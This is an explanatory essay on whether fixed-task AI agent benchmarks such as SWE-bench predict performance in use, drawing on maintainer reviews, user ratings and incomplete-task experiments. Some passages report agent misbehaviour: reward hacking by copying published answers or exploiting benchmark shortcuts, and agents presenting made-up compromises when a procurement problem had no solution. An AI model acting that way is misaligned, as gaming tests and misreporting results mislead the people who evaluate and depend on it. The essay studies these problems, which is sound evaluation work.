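# Do AI agent benchmarks with fixed task inputs predict performance in use?

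## What do agent benchmarks hold fixed, and what is ecological validity?

An AI agent is a language model set up to act as well as write. It can run commands, open and change files, look at the result and choose its next step. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and a memory of earlier steps, and runs the loop in which the model acts. A scaffold can be as small as the one described in *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research organisation Epoch AI publishes its own test runs. It is a plain loop with one tool for shell commands and two for viewing and editing files. Even a small scaffold affects the results, so a score reflects both the model and the scaffold. Scores rose significantly in February 2026 when Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits (caps on how much text a model may read and write).

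A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most agent benchmarks are fixed-task benchmarks, which give every agent the same complete task statement and materials and score only the outcome. This makes agents comparable and allows automatic scoring. But people also use the scores to predict how well an agent will do at work, where task statements are often incomplete and somebody has to decide what to look at, whether the result is good enough to hand over, and when to ask questions. Whether fixed-task scores predict performance under those conditions is an empirical question.

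### One SWE-bench task from start to finish

SWE-bench is the obvious example because so many later coding benchmarks copy its format. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an "issue" there, and a contributor who has a fix submits a "pull request", which the project's maintainers merge or reject. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) started from about 93,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that came with tests. Each of these became one task.

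1. The agent receives the issue text: title, description, and any comments from before work on the human fix began. The median length is 140 words.
2. It also receives the repository, meaning the project's whole folder of code, as it stood just before the human fix. The median repository has just under 1,900 files and about 400,000 lines.
3. The agent produces a patch, a file that lists lines to add and remove. The human fix usually changes about 15 lines in a single function.
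4. Evaluation software applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository and runs tests that the agent has not seen. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch cures the problem. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both times and check that nothing else has broken. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.
5. The task counts as resolved if every one of these tests passes. Otherwise it scores zero.

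The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, managed 1.96%.

In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened, and this subset became a standard benchmark. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed", and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives the company's reasons for dropping it. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists successors that add other programming languages, images and longer tasks, but Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RealSWE* that these successors generally still pair each task with a single canonical description.

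### What the format settles in advance

The agent works on a task that somebody else has picked. It does not choose among a hundred open issues or judge whether a complaint describes a bug, because the maintainers settled that when they merged the fix.

Benchmark builders also check that the task can be done. Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests on the human fix and discarded every candidate task that failed to install or in which no test went from failing to passing. They also discarded tasks whose tests call functions that the human fix introduced, since nobody could guess the names from the issue. For the Verified subset, 93 developers checked the issues for clarity and the tests for fairness, with three developers reviewing each task. According to OpenAI, they did this because many of the original issue statements allowed several valid readings while the tests covered only one.

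The screening is reasonable for measurement, because without it an agent that chose another sensible reading would have scored zero. But it deliberately removes requests with several sensible readings, which are part of ordinary work. In a separate review, Epoch AI calls the result a somewhat biased subset of real coding, with clearly written issues and unambiguous solutions; around 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Newer collections have the same kind of filter. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), for example, includes a prompt for grading each issue on a scale from well specified to vague.

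The agent's only materials are the issue and the repository. Epoch AI's runs have no network access, and its software deletes the part of the project's history that postdates the issue, so the model cannot look up the human fix. The inputs are still only partly fixed, because the agent has to find the fifteen lines that matter among 400,000. The original paper contains a rough measurement of how much the score depends on what the model is given to read. In those experiments, the models did not browse the repository; a program supplied the files. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of tasks with files from an ordinary keyword search, and 4.8% with exactly the files that the human fix had edited. When the researchers also hid everything in those files except the edited lines and 15 lines on either side, it resolved 5.9%, about three times the keyword-search score, though only the selection of text had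 changed.

Those percentages don't show how current models perform, and current agents search for themselves with shell commands. SWE-bench therefore now tests an agent's ability to search, but only within a closed collection that is certain to contain the place that needs fixing.

The agent also has no one to ask, whereas the human contributors could ask the person who opened the issue. Jimenez and colleagues saved some of the developers' discussion in a separate field, expecting it to contain suggestions for a solution, but left it out of their experiments.

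Lastly, a patch that breaks working code scores zero, the same as an empty submission, so the best policy for a high score is always to submit something, however slim the chances. In the original experiments, among the patches that applied cleanly but made no fail-to-pass test pass, 60% to 70% left the test results unchanged, and the rest broke something that had worked before. A maintainer would care a great deal about that difference, but it doesn't affect the score.

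### One bug report in two forms

These conditions narrow or remove three decisions that an agent has to make at work. Information selection means choosing what to read, inspect or test, and when to stop looking. SWE-bench limits this choice to one repository. Confidence is the agent's estimate of how likely it is to be right, which bears on whether to hand over the work, check it again or abstain (decline to answer or act). An agent can make this estimate on SWE-bench, but abstaining never raises its score. Help-seeking means asking a person for information, a decision or permission, which the format does not allow.

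An invented bug shows how the decisions hang together. Suppose that a function called `read_table` crashes on an empty file. The benchmark version of the report would look something like this:

> If I create an empty file and call `read_table` on it, I get an IndexError. I'm on version 2.1 with Python 3.9. I expected an empty table, the same as for a file that has only a header row.

A colleague might well send the message that Kim and colleagues use as their example: "this crashes on empty input—fix it."

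The short message leaves two information gaps, which are things the agent needs to know but doesn't. The first is what "this" refers to, which the agent can find out from the repository by feeding empty input to likely functions until one crashes. The second is what should happen instead of the crash, which may not be written down anywhere. An empty table, a clear error message and a silent skip are all defensible, but the hidden test may accept only one. If the neighbouring functions all return empty tables, the agent can guess with some confidence. If they handle empty input in different ways, a sensible colleague would ask. The agent therefore has to look at the code and judge how far it settles the question before deciding whether to ask.

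Kim and colleagues also counted how common the two forms are. They took 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of them there was only a statement of the problem, at most with extras such as a link or a date. Among 1,229 task statements from SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor SWE-bench Pro, 7% were that bare. (Bare does not have to mean short. The real requests averaged 1,427 characters.)

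They then used the language model GPT-5.4 to help cut 381 of the benchmark tasks down to the realistic form and reword them, without changing the underlying task or its reference solution. They ran seven models on both versions, and all seven did worse on the rewritten tasks, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 42.1% to 36.7%. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, but it had started only one point behind second place, which is within the reported spread, so the move is weak evidence of a real change in ranking.

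For bug fixes, leaving out the desired behaviour lowered performance by about 8 points, while leaving out reproduction steps or details of the user's environment made no measurable difference. This fits the invented example. An agent can often work out how to trigger a crash, but not always what the user wants to happen instead.

The 6.4-point loss is harder to interpret. If the tests enforce a requirement that the short version leaves out, some of the loss comes from wrong guesses that no amount of skill would have prevented. The comparison isolates the effect of an incomplete statement on an agent that has to guess, and an agent with someone to ask might lose less. Researchers who study asking for clarification also need incomplete issues. *Asking What Matters* (2026) creates them by having a language model remove error details, expected behaviour or outside references from a GitHub issue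 while keeping it realistic.

### Ecological validity

A test is usually said to lack ecological validity when its conditions don't match working conditions. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, where they criticise tests of human-like thinking in AI for relying on simplified tasks. The term has a confused history, and its older meaning is useful here.

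The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term in the 1940s for something much narrower. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) explain in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* that he meant the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the property of the world it indicates. Their companion commentary, *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* (2020), illustrates this with guessing a stranger's age. If *Y* is the true age, *X* is a cue such as hair colour and *J* is the guess, then the cue's ecological validity is the correlation between *X* and *Y*. The correlation between *X* and *J* measures how far the observer uses the cue, and the match between *Y* and *J* is the observer's success. In this scheme, ecological validity is a property of cues, so it makes no sense to ask whether a laboratory has any.

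Brunswik objected that laboratory experiments often used cues that were more reliable than natural ones. In the rat experiments of his day, the food might always lie to the right, which made direction a perfect cue, whereas cues in a natural environment are mostly somewhere between perfect and useless. He proposed representative design, in which researchers should define the situations they care about and sample from them, just as they already sampled subjects. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, calls the habit of sampling subjects but not situations a "double standard". Psychologists would recruit from 50 to several hundred people to judge someone's character, have them all judge the same person, and then report on how well people judge others.

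SWE-bench does better than that, since it has thousands of situations. But they all come from merged pull requests with tests in a dozen popular Python projects, and the Verified subset contains only those screened for clarity. Hammond's rule is that one may generalise only to the kinds of circumstances one has sampled, so the scores support conclusions only about issues of that sort, however many models are tested.

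Later psychologists called an experiment ecologically valid if it resembled the "real world". Hammond regards this as a corruption because it applies Brunswik's term for a property of cues to the separate idea of representative design, and omits the hard part of representative design, which is specifying the conditions one wants to generalise to. Holleman and colleagues add that researchers often use the phrase to dismiss experiments without giving any criteria. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, however, holds that a change of meaning is not a problem in itself. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, defends both uses, arguing that the ecological validity of the cues in an experiment determines that of the experiment.

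The two bug reports fit Kihlstrom's view rather well. The request is the cue, and what the person wants is the property it indicates. Screening for clarity makes the request a nearly perfect cue, as in the maze where food is always on the right. The colleague's message is a much weaker cue. Screening therefore raises the request's ecological validity, in Brunswik's sense, above its natural level, and this is why the benchmark loses ecological validity in the modern sense.

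Hammond's practical demand applies whichever usage one prefers. From here on, ecological validity means how closely a test's tasks and conditions match those to which someone applies its results, so it is undefined until that person names the application. SWE-bench might have fairly high ecological validity for a team that gives its agent fully written tickets, but low validity for a team that types one-line requests.

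Ecological validity is distinct from three related terms. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. External validity is whether a result from one set of subjects, tasks and conditions holds for others. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later, separately measured outcome, such as whether maintainers merge an agent's patches.

Clinicians who test memory and attention have long had to distinguish how closely a test resembles everyday life from how well it predicts how a patient will cope at home. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of tests for people with schizophrenia, uses the word "verisimilitude" for the resemblance between a test's demands and those of everyday life, and notes that it rests on judgement rather than any empirical indicator. The same distinction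 between resemblance and prediction applies to agent benchmarks. SWE-bench leaves out help-seeking, but its scores could still rank agents correctly for a job if the agents that write the best patches also tend to know when to ask for help.

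## How well do benchmark scores predict results in use?

To measure how well a benchmark predicts performance in use, researchers would ideally score several dozen agents on it, put the same agents to work, and compare the scores with the results. The two studies closest to this design both concern software, and one compares only five models and the other only three.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

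In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared SWE-bench Verified's test results with the judgements of people who maintain the software projects its tasks come from. It recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Those three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers judged patches that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in Epoch AI's test runs, before Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold.

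The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches on GitHub and said whether they would merge each one or request changes. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. The projects' automatic checks could not run on the old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore their usual requirement that patches include tests, which helped the agents because they had not been asked to write any. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI, although they may have recognised the style of some.

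One maintainer may send back a patch that another would merge. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the human-written patches that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided every agent's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7), and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjustment is rough because an acceptance rate estimated from 47 patches is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across the three projects, the gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person judged all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there might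 be due to the project or to a strict reviewer.

METR also replaced the merge decision with a looser standard, passing any patch that the maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and got much the same result. It then checked its assumption that maintainers would refuse every patch that had failed the tests. Maintainers looked at 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. METR did not pick these patches at random, so this is a rough check of the assumption, not an estimate of how often the tests reject valid fixes.

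All of the rejected patches had passed every test, and the maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each one. From least to most serious, the reasons were poor code quality (verbose code or departures from the project's conventions), breaking other code, and failing to resolve the issue or having bugs in the patch itself. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its patches failed at the core of the task. Claude Opus 4 produced only slightly more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

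The evidence on progress over time is much weaker. Merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not significant at the 5% level. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. METR treats the trend as suggestive at most, and the study does not establish that benchmark gains increasingly overstate real progress.

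METR does not conclude from the 24 points that agents are incapable of writing mergeable patches, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The comparison with humans is also not fair, because the agents had one attempt while human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR still regards benchmarks as useful for comparing models. It warns that models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 might give different results, and that maintainers' standards may change as agents write more of the code.

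The same patches were run against the tests and reviewed by the maintainers, so the 24-point gap measures the difference between those two ways of judging them. It is not direct evidence about fixed inputs, because the agents always worked from screened, clearly written issues and could not ask questions. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical and covered only the benchmark's own tasks. The study therefore shows how to interpret a score on those tasks, but not how well the score predicts success on future ones.

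An earlier METR study, a randomised trial reported in 2025, measured an outcome at work and found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could resolve between 40% and 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks by themselves. METR says that the maintainer study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. If maintainers would send back half of the patches that pass, developers who receive such patches have to find and fix their faults. The trial tested early-2025 tools used by developers, so it cannot show how much time current agents save, or whether higher-scoring models save more.

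### Do users prefer the agents that score higher?

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark scores with ratings from people using an agent for their own work. The agent was OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that users instruct through a web page. Several of the researchers work for the company behind it. Each time the agent stopped, users saw an invitation to rate its performance from one to five stars. The data cover more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users, who sent a median of ten messages per session. Unlike in fixed-task benchmarks, users chose and worded their own tasks and could answer, correct or redirect the agent.

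In two separate tests, the platform randomly assigned a model to each new conversation. In the first, users rated Claude Sonnet 4 higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 5.9%. In the second, they rated GPT-5 lower than Claude Sonnet 4 by 7.8%. Because assignment was random, the differences in ratings were probably due to the models rather than to differences in users or tasks.

However, only about 5% of sessions, 1,747 in all, received a rating. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict satisfaction from features of a session, such as the user's tone and whether the agent pushed code to the repository, and then used the rated sessions to correct the predictions. The predictions correlated only weakly with real ratings (0.29), but they narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40%. In the first test, the interval from human ratings alone ran from −4.0% to 11.8%, so the two Claude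 models might have been equally good. With the predictions added, it ran from 2.0% to 8.1%, which excluded zero.

They then sorted the sessions into seven types of task, matched each type with a benchmark, and compared the change in ratings with the change in score. A positive number means the newer model of the pair did better.

| Type of task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4: ratings | Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5: ratings | Benchmark |
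|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | +24.2% | +22.8% | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Repairing automatic build checks | +20.0% | −4.4% | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing issues in existing code | +15.7% | +12.4% | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing underspecified issues | +14.1% | +9.7% | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research on the web | +11.6% | 0.0% | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1% | +2.3% | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | +0.6% | −5.5% | −17.9% | +19.0% |

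For the two Claude models, the correlation between the columns is 0.66. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, Chen and colleagues report −0.11 in their text and −0.18 in their table, but the differences printed in the table give a correlation of about +0.3, so even the sign is in doubt. Seven points are too few to establish either correlation. The standard 95% confidence interval around 0.66 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.9. Some task types also have as few as 35 ratings, so the smaller differences in ratings may be due to chance. The researchers call this part of the work exploratory.

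GPT-5 outscored Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, yet users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 overall and on four of the seven task types. Sessions with GPT-5 also had 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer code pushes, which Chen and colleagues interpret as signs that people gave up earlier. Fewer messages alone could mean that users got the right answer at once, but those users would presumably still have pushed the code.

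The study cannot show whether fixed inputs caused the reversal, because real sessions differ from the benchmarks in their tasks, wording, opportunities for correction and standard of success all at once. One of the disagreements concerns underspecified issues, which is some reason to suspect fixed inputs. Star ratings also do not measure correct work, since a user may mark an agent down for being slow or unpleasant to deal with. Ratings correlated only weakly with pushing and committing code, at about 0.1.

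### Production tasks and deployment cases

Another approach is to build the benchmark from work that companies need done. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 tasks from seven companies, in human resources, finance, procurement, software, healthcare and technology research. In one task, the agent receives 24 CVs and must choose the six best candidates for an internship, partly on vague criteria such as passion for new technology. Its score depends on how well its choices match the people who were invited to interview. In another, it must find the cheapest combination of parts from a spreadsheet of 2,000 items that meets constraints the buyer has only partly written down.

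Lu and colleagues looked for partner companies with authentic tasks, agents that contributed to revenue, varied inputs, experts who could help set the scoring criteria, and a willingness to share anonymised data. This is a sensible way to build a test, but the companies were not a random sample, so the results apply to firms of this kind.

Building the benchmark also showed how much a written request can leave out. Lu and colleagues spent about a month with each company, meeting at least weekly. One partner in clinical data said that it needed Word documents converted into a structured file format. In the meetings, the researchers learnt that the job also involved identifying the phases of a clinical trial, extracting the rules that trigger each step, matching them to form fields and checking the constraints. They tried to keep the task statements as vague as the original requests, because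 clarifying them would have removed much of the difficulty.

Among 14 combinations of six models and four commercial agent products, the best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.4 out of 100. No combination scored above 39 in human resources, while the best reached 88 in procurement. When a procurement problem had no feasible solution, the agents usually presented a made-up compromise instead of saying so.

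The 64.4 doesn't measure a gap between research benchmarks and production, although Lu and colleagues describe it as one. The tasks, graders and scale are all new, so there is no earlier score on the same work to compare it with. AlphaEval has higher ecological validity than SWE-bench for a company that does these kinds of jobs, but showing that its scores predict results would require comparing them with how the agents later performed for the companies. Claude Opus 4.6 judged many of the tasks and was also the strongest contestant, and language models tend to favour their own output. Favouritism is unlikely to explain all of its lead, though, because the model agreed with two human experts 85% and 90% of the time in a sample of 1,000 judgements, and it also led in procurement, where a program checks the answers.

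Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI product companies, and 63% had low confidence that a model update improved their product. This suggests that published scores are not enough for these companies to judge whether an update is an improvement.

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) present 28 deployment cases from education, software, healthcare and law, and conclude that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is "systematic, cross-domain, and recurring rather than anecdotal". The cases cannot support that conclusion, because the paper gives no procedure for choosing them and every one is an example of a gap. Learning how often systems with good scores fail in use would require a list of systems that scored well and a record of what happened to each, including those that worked.

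Many of the cases also have little to do with language-model agents. They include a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, false alarms from heart monitors in intensive care, and a hospital model that missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. (The paper gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places.) The collection is more useful as a list of ways a score can mislead. Mondal and Bhardwaj sort these into three groups: a convenient measure stands in for the real goal, a test catches only immediate results, or an average hides failures among particular people. Generated code that passes its tests but contains a security hole belongs to the first group, and they cite a finding that about 40% of one coding assistant's completions had such holes.

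### Five causes of a shortfall

An agent's benchmark score can be higher than its performance in use for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. The invented bug in `read_table`, a crash on an empty file, can illustrate these reasons.

| Cause | What happens with `read_table` | What would fix the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading | The patch handles a file of zero bytes and still crashes on one that contains only spaces, but the hidden test tries only the first | Better tests |
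| Exploitable tests | The agent finds the project's own fix and copies it | Closing off access to the answer |
| Missing quality standards | The patch works, but repeats code that the project already has in a shared function | Review by a maintainer |
| No iteration | A maintainer would ask for the shared function, but the agent never receives the comment | A round of comments and revision |
| Fixed inputs | At work, the message doesn't say what should happen instead of the crash | Tasks with information gaps and someone to ask |

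Faults in grading are common. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues audited ten widely used agent benchmarks with their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that they found serious faults in seven. Either a trivial agent could pass without the ability the benchmark was meant to test, or the grader gave credit for incorrect work. The maintainers in METR's study found the second kind of fault each time they rejected a patch for not fixing the issue.

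Exploitable tests involve something the agent does. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, divide the problem into three steps: the benchmark leaves a shortcut within reach, the agent takes it, and the score counts the result as evidence of ability. Their method uses a language model to look for all three in the records of finished runs. If an agent opens a file of answers but makes no use of it, for instance, the score stands. They define the inflation as

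*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended),

where the first term is the score with the shortcut and the second is the score on the same task without it. One task asked an agent to discover an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best known network, with 60 comparisons, had already been published. The agent reproduced it with no sign of a search of its own and received full marks.

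Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. They found exposed shortcuts and reward hacking (raising a score without doing the intended work) in 67.0% of runs on one benchmark, Frontier Science, and in 66.7% of the tasks of another, AutoLab. Those figures do not describe the other 13. In the paired comparisons, *G* was between 0.45 and 1.00, but those comparisons covered only tasks with a second score, so the range does not show average inflation across agent benchmarks. Scores on a benchmark with such shortcuts can still overstate performance in use, because an employer's unsolved problem has no published solution for the agent to find.

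METR's 24-point gap reflects both faulty grading and missing quality standards. It is larger than it would be in many workplaces because the agents couldn't revise their work. With the maintainers' comments, they could probably have repaired some of the patches. A one-attempt benchmark can even underestimate the results of a team that always reviews an agent's first attempt and sends it back.

Kim and colleagues' experiment with realistic requests gives more direct evidence about fixed inputs, but its 6.4-point loss can't be added to METR's figure because the two studies used different models, and the hidden tests in the rewritten tasks have the same weaknesses as those in the original tasks. No study has yet measured a shortfall at work and estimated how much of it each of the five causes explains.

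### Are rankings safer than scores?

Many people consult a benchmark only to choose an agent. Inflated scores might not matter to them if every agent's score is inflated in the same way. If a benchmark adds 20 points to every agent's true performance, or doubles it, the order stays the same. Ndzomga similarly argues that rankings are easier to defend than absolute scores.

One experiment looked for a way to save money on testing, since running one agent on one benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars. It used eight agent benchmarks with published task-by-task results to test whether an agent's performance on a selection of tasks could predict its result on the whole set. The tasks were chosen using some of the agents, and the predictions were tested on others. In the hardest versions, the new agents either used a scaffold that hadn't been used in choosing the tasks or had joined the leaderboard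 later.

He measured the accuracy of predicted scores by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. For rankings, he used Spearman's correlation between the predicted and actual order, where 1 means a perfect match. He also used Kendall's τ, from which the proportion of pairs in the right order can be calculated as (τ + 1)/2. When he held out single agents, *R*² was 0.90 and Spearman's correlation was 0.95. When he held out whole scaffolds, *R*² fell to 0.65, but Spearman's correlation was still 0.92 and Kendall's τ was 0.80, which means about nine in ten pairs of agents were in the right order. On one benchmark of web tasks, *R*² fell below zero while Spearman's correlation stayed above 0.90.

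These figures use whichever method of choosing tasks worked best on each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, the results with new scaffolds were 0.50 for scores and 0.87 for rankings, so the contrast remains. The simplest successful rule was to keep only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The 33 scaffolds are weaker evidence than they appear, because 23 of them belong to Terminal-Bench and the other seven benchmarks have only two each.

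Ndzomga makes a good case that a partial run can rank agents nearly as well as a full run, but that doesn't show that either ranking would hold in use. The selected tasks are part of the full benchmark, which guarantees some agreement between the two rankings. More importantly, agents receive the same fixed inputs in both runs. If one agent asks sensible questions and another guesses, that difference affects neither ranking, even when the two agree perfectly. The argument about constant distortions also requires every agent to gain or lose in the same way when it leaves the benchmark, which won't happen if the agents differ in skills the benchmark doesn't test.

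There is some evidence that benchmarks distort some agents' results more than others'. METR used its data to estimate time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Judged by the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first of the five models with 50 minutes, followed by GPT-5 with 39, Claude Opus 4 with 35 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 31. Judged by the maintainers' decisions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came first, with 8 minutes, but the other three reversed order, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 6, Claude Opus 4 at 4 and GPT-5 at 2. The estimates are shaky because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths, and METR stands by only the general finding that the tests greatly overstate the horizons. However, the new order does fit the maintainers' complaints about GPT-5's code quality.

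The ranking of models can also depend on the scaffold. Ndzomga held out scaffolds to test his choice of tasks, but did not test whether models keep the same ranking when the scaffold changes. In Lu and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5.2 by 50.8 to 39.5 in Claude Code, but GPT-5.2 led by 54.9 to 49.9 in GitHub Copilot. Repeated runs of the best combination varied by only about two points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the reversal if the other combinations vary as little. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in every product, which suggests that large differences between models are more likely than small ones to hold across scaffolds.

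How agents rank can also depend on the mix of work. In Lu and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.6 in Codex beat Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code by 53.5 to 50.8 on plain average scores. When they weighted the same scores by what it would cost to pay people to do the tasks in each field, Gemini 3 Pro came out slightly ahead.

The ratings that Chen and colleagues collected are the most direct evidence of how agents rank in actual use. Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which matched the results on most of the benchmarks. They also rated Claude Sonnet 4 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 scored higher on the benchmarks. Two comparisons on one platform can't establish how often such reversals occur, but they do show that people don't always prefer to work with the higher-scoring agent.

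## Why might an agent that scores higher do worse in use?

Even if a benchmark's grading is perfect, a lower-scoring agent can do better in use because it may be worse at fully specified tasks but better at noticing when a task is missing information. A simple mathematical model shows how large these differences must be to change the ranking.

### Two imaginary agents

Let *s* be an agent's success rate when it has everything it needs, which is what a fixed-task benchmark measures. Let *q* be the share of tasks at work that have an information gap, *d* the chance that the agent notices the gap and fills it, and *g* the chance that it succeeds by guessing if it doesn't. Assume that an agent that fills a gap then succeeds at its normal rate. This gives

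success in use = (1 − *q*)*s* + *q*[*ds* + (1 − *d*)*g*].

The part before the plus sign covers complete tasks, and the rest covers tasks with gaps. As an illustration, suppose that half of all tasks have gaps (*q* = 0.5) and that guesses succeed 5% of the time (*g* = 0.05).

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score (*s*) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Chance of filling a gap (*d*) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
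| Success on tasks with gaps | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Success in use | 0.56 | 0.725 |

Agent A scores 10 points higher than B on the benchmark but more than 16 points lower in use. The formula is equivalent to *s* − *q*(1 − *d*)(*s* − *g*), the benchmark score minus a loss that grows with *q*. The loss is 0.68*q* for A and 0.15*q* for B. Since A starts 0.10 ahead, B overtakes it when *q* passes 0.10/0.53, or about 0.19. A is the better choice for an employer with fewer gaps than that.

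The share of tasks that must have gaps before B overtakes A depends heavily on the assumptions. If guesses succeeded 60% of the time, B would overtake A only when half of all tasks had gaps, and if they succeeded 80% of the time, it never would. If A filled 70% of gaps instead of 20%, B would overtake it only when 95% of tasks had gaps. A reversal therefore requires gaps to be common and hard to guess, and the agents to differ more in filling them than in basic ability.

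### Reversals in experiments

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ranking of real models changes when tasks are incomplete. They wrote a complete version of 48 tasks and six further versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints on the agent's actions were ambiguous or missing. They ran each of five models in each of four scaffolds three times on every version, for 20,160 runs in total. A run counted as a success if the agent finished the original task and kept to all its constraints. The table gives averages over the four scaffolds.

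| Model | Complete tasks | Incomplete tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82% | 25% |
| GLM-5.3 | 69% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 20% |

The two GPT-5.6 models came first and second on complete tasks but fourth and fifth on incomplete ones. Most workplaces have both kinds of task, so the order there depends on *q*. On these averages, DeepSeek V4 Flash would overtake GPT-5.6 Sol once about a fifth of tasks were incomplete, but GLM-5.3 would overtake it only once more than two-thirds were.

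Agents that asked a question in this experiment got no reply, so the right-hand column mostly measures guessing. To estimate what replies would have changed, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average for the same model and scaffold on the complete version of the task. This puts observed values into the *ds* + (1 − *d*)*g* part of the formula. The models' ranking stayed the same. The estimate favors agents that ask, because it assumes that a single question recovers all the missing information.

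*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 planning tasks, such as planning delivery routes and staff rotas. The agent can question a language model playing an operator who knows facts missing from the agent's records, for instance that one vehicle must be back by 10:00. Each plan receives a loss from 0, for the best possible plan, to 1, for a plan that nobody could carry out.

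GLM-5.3 Flash did better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when the agents received all the facts at the start, with an average loss of 0.173 against 0.258, but its first plans were worse when the agents had to ask for the facts, with 0.979 against 0.819. It asked 0.6 questions per task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked 5.9. The other two models kept their ranks, with GPT-6.1 Sol first and Gemini 3.8 Flash second in both conditions. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the operator's replies, which may have helped it.

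Together, the two experiments show that reversals occur among current models when essential information is missing, but not how often they occur at work, because the researchers chose which information to remove. Kim and colleagues' more realistic requests lowered success rates much less: DeepSeek V4 Pro kept about 85% of its original success rate without asking any questions. A 5% success rate for guesses is therefore too low for short requests of that kind.

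### What the formula leaves out

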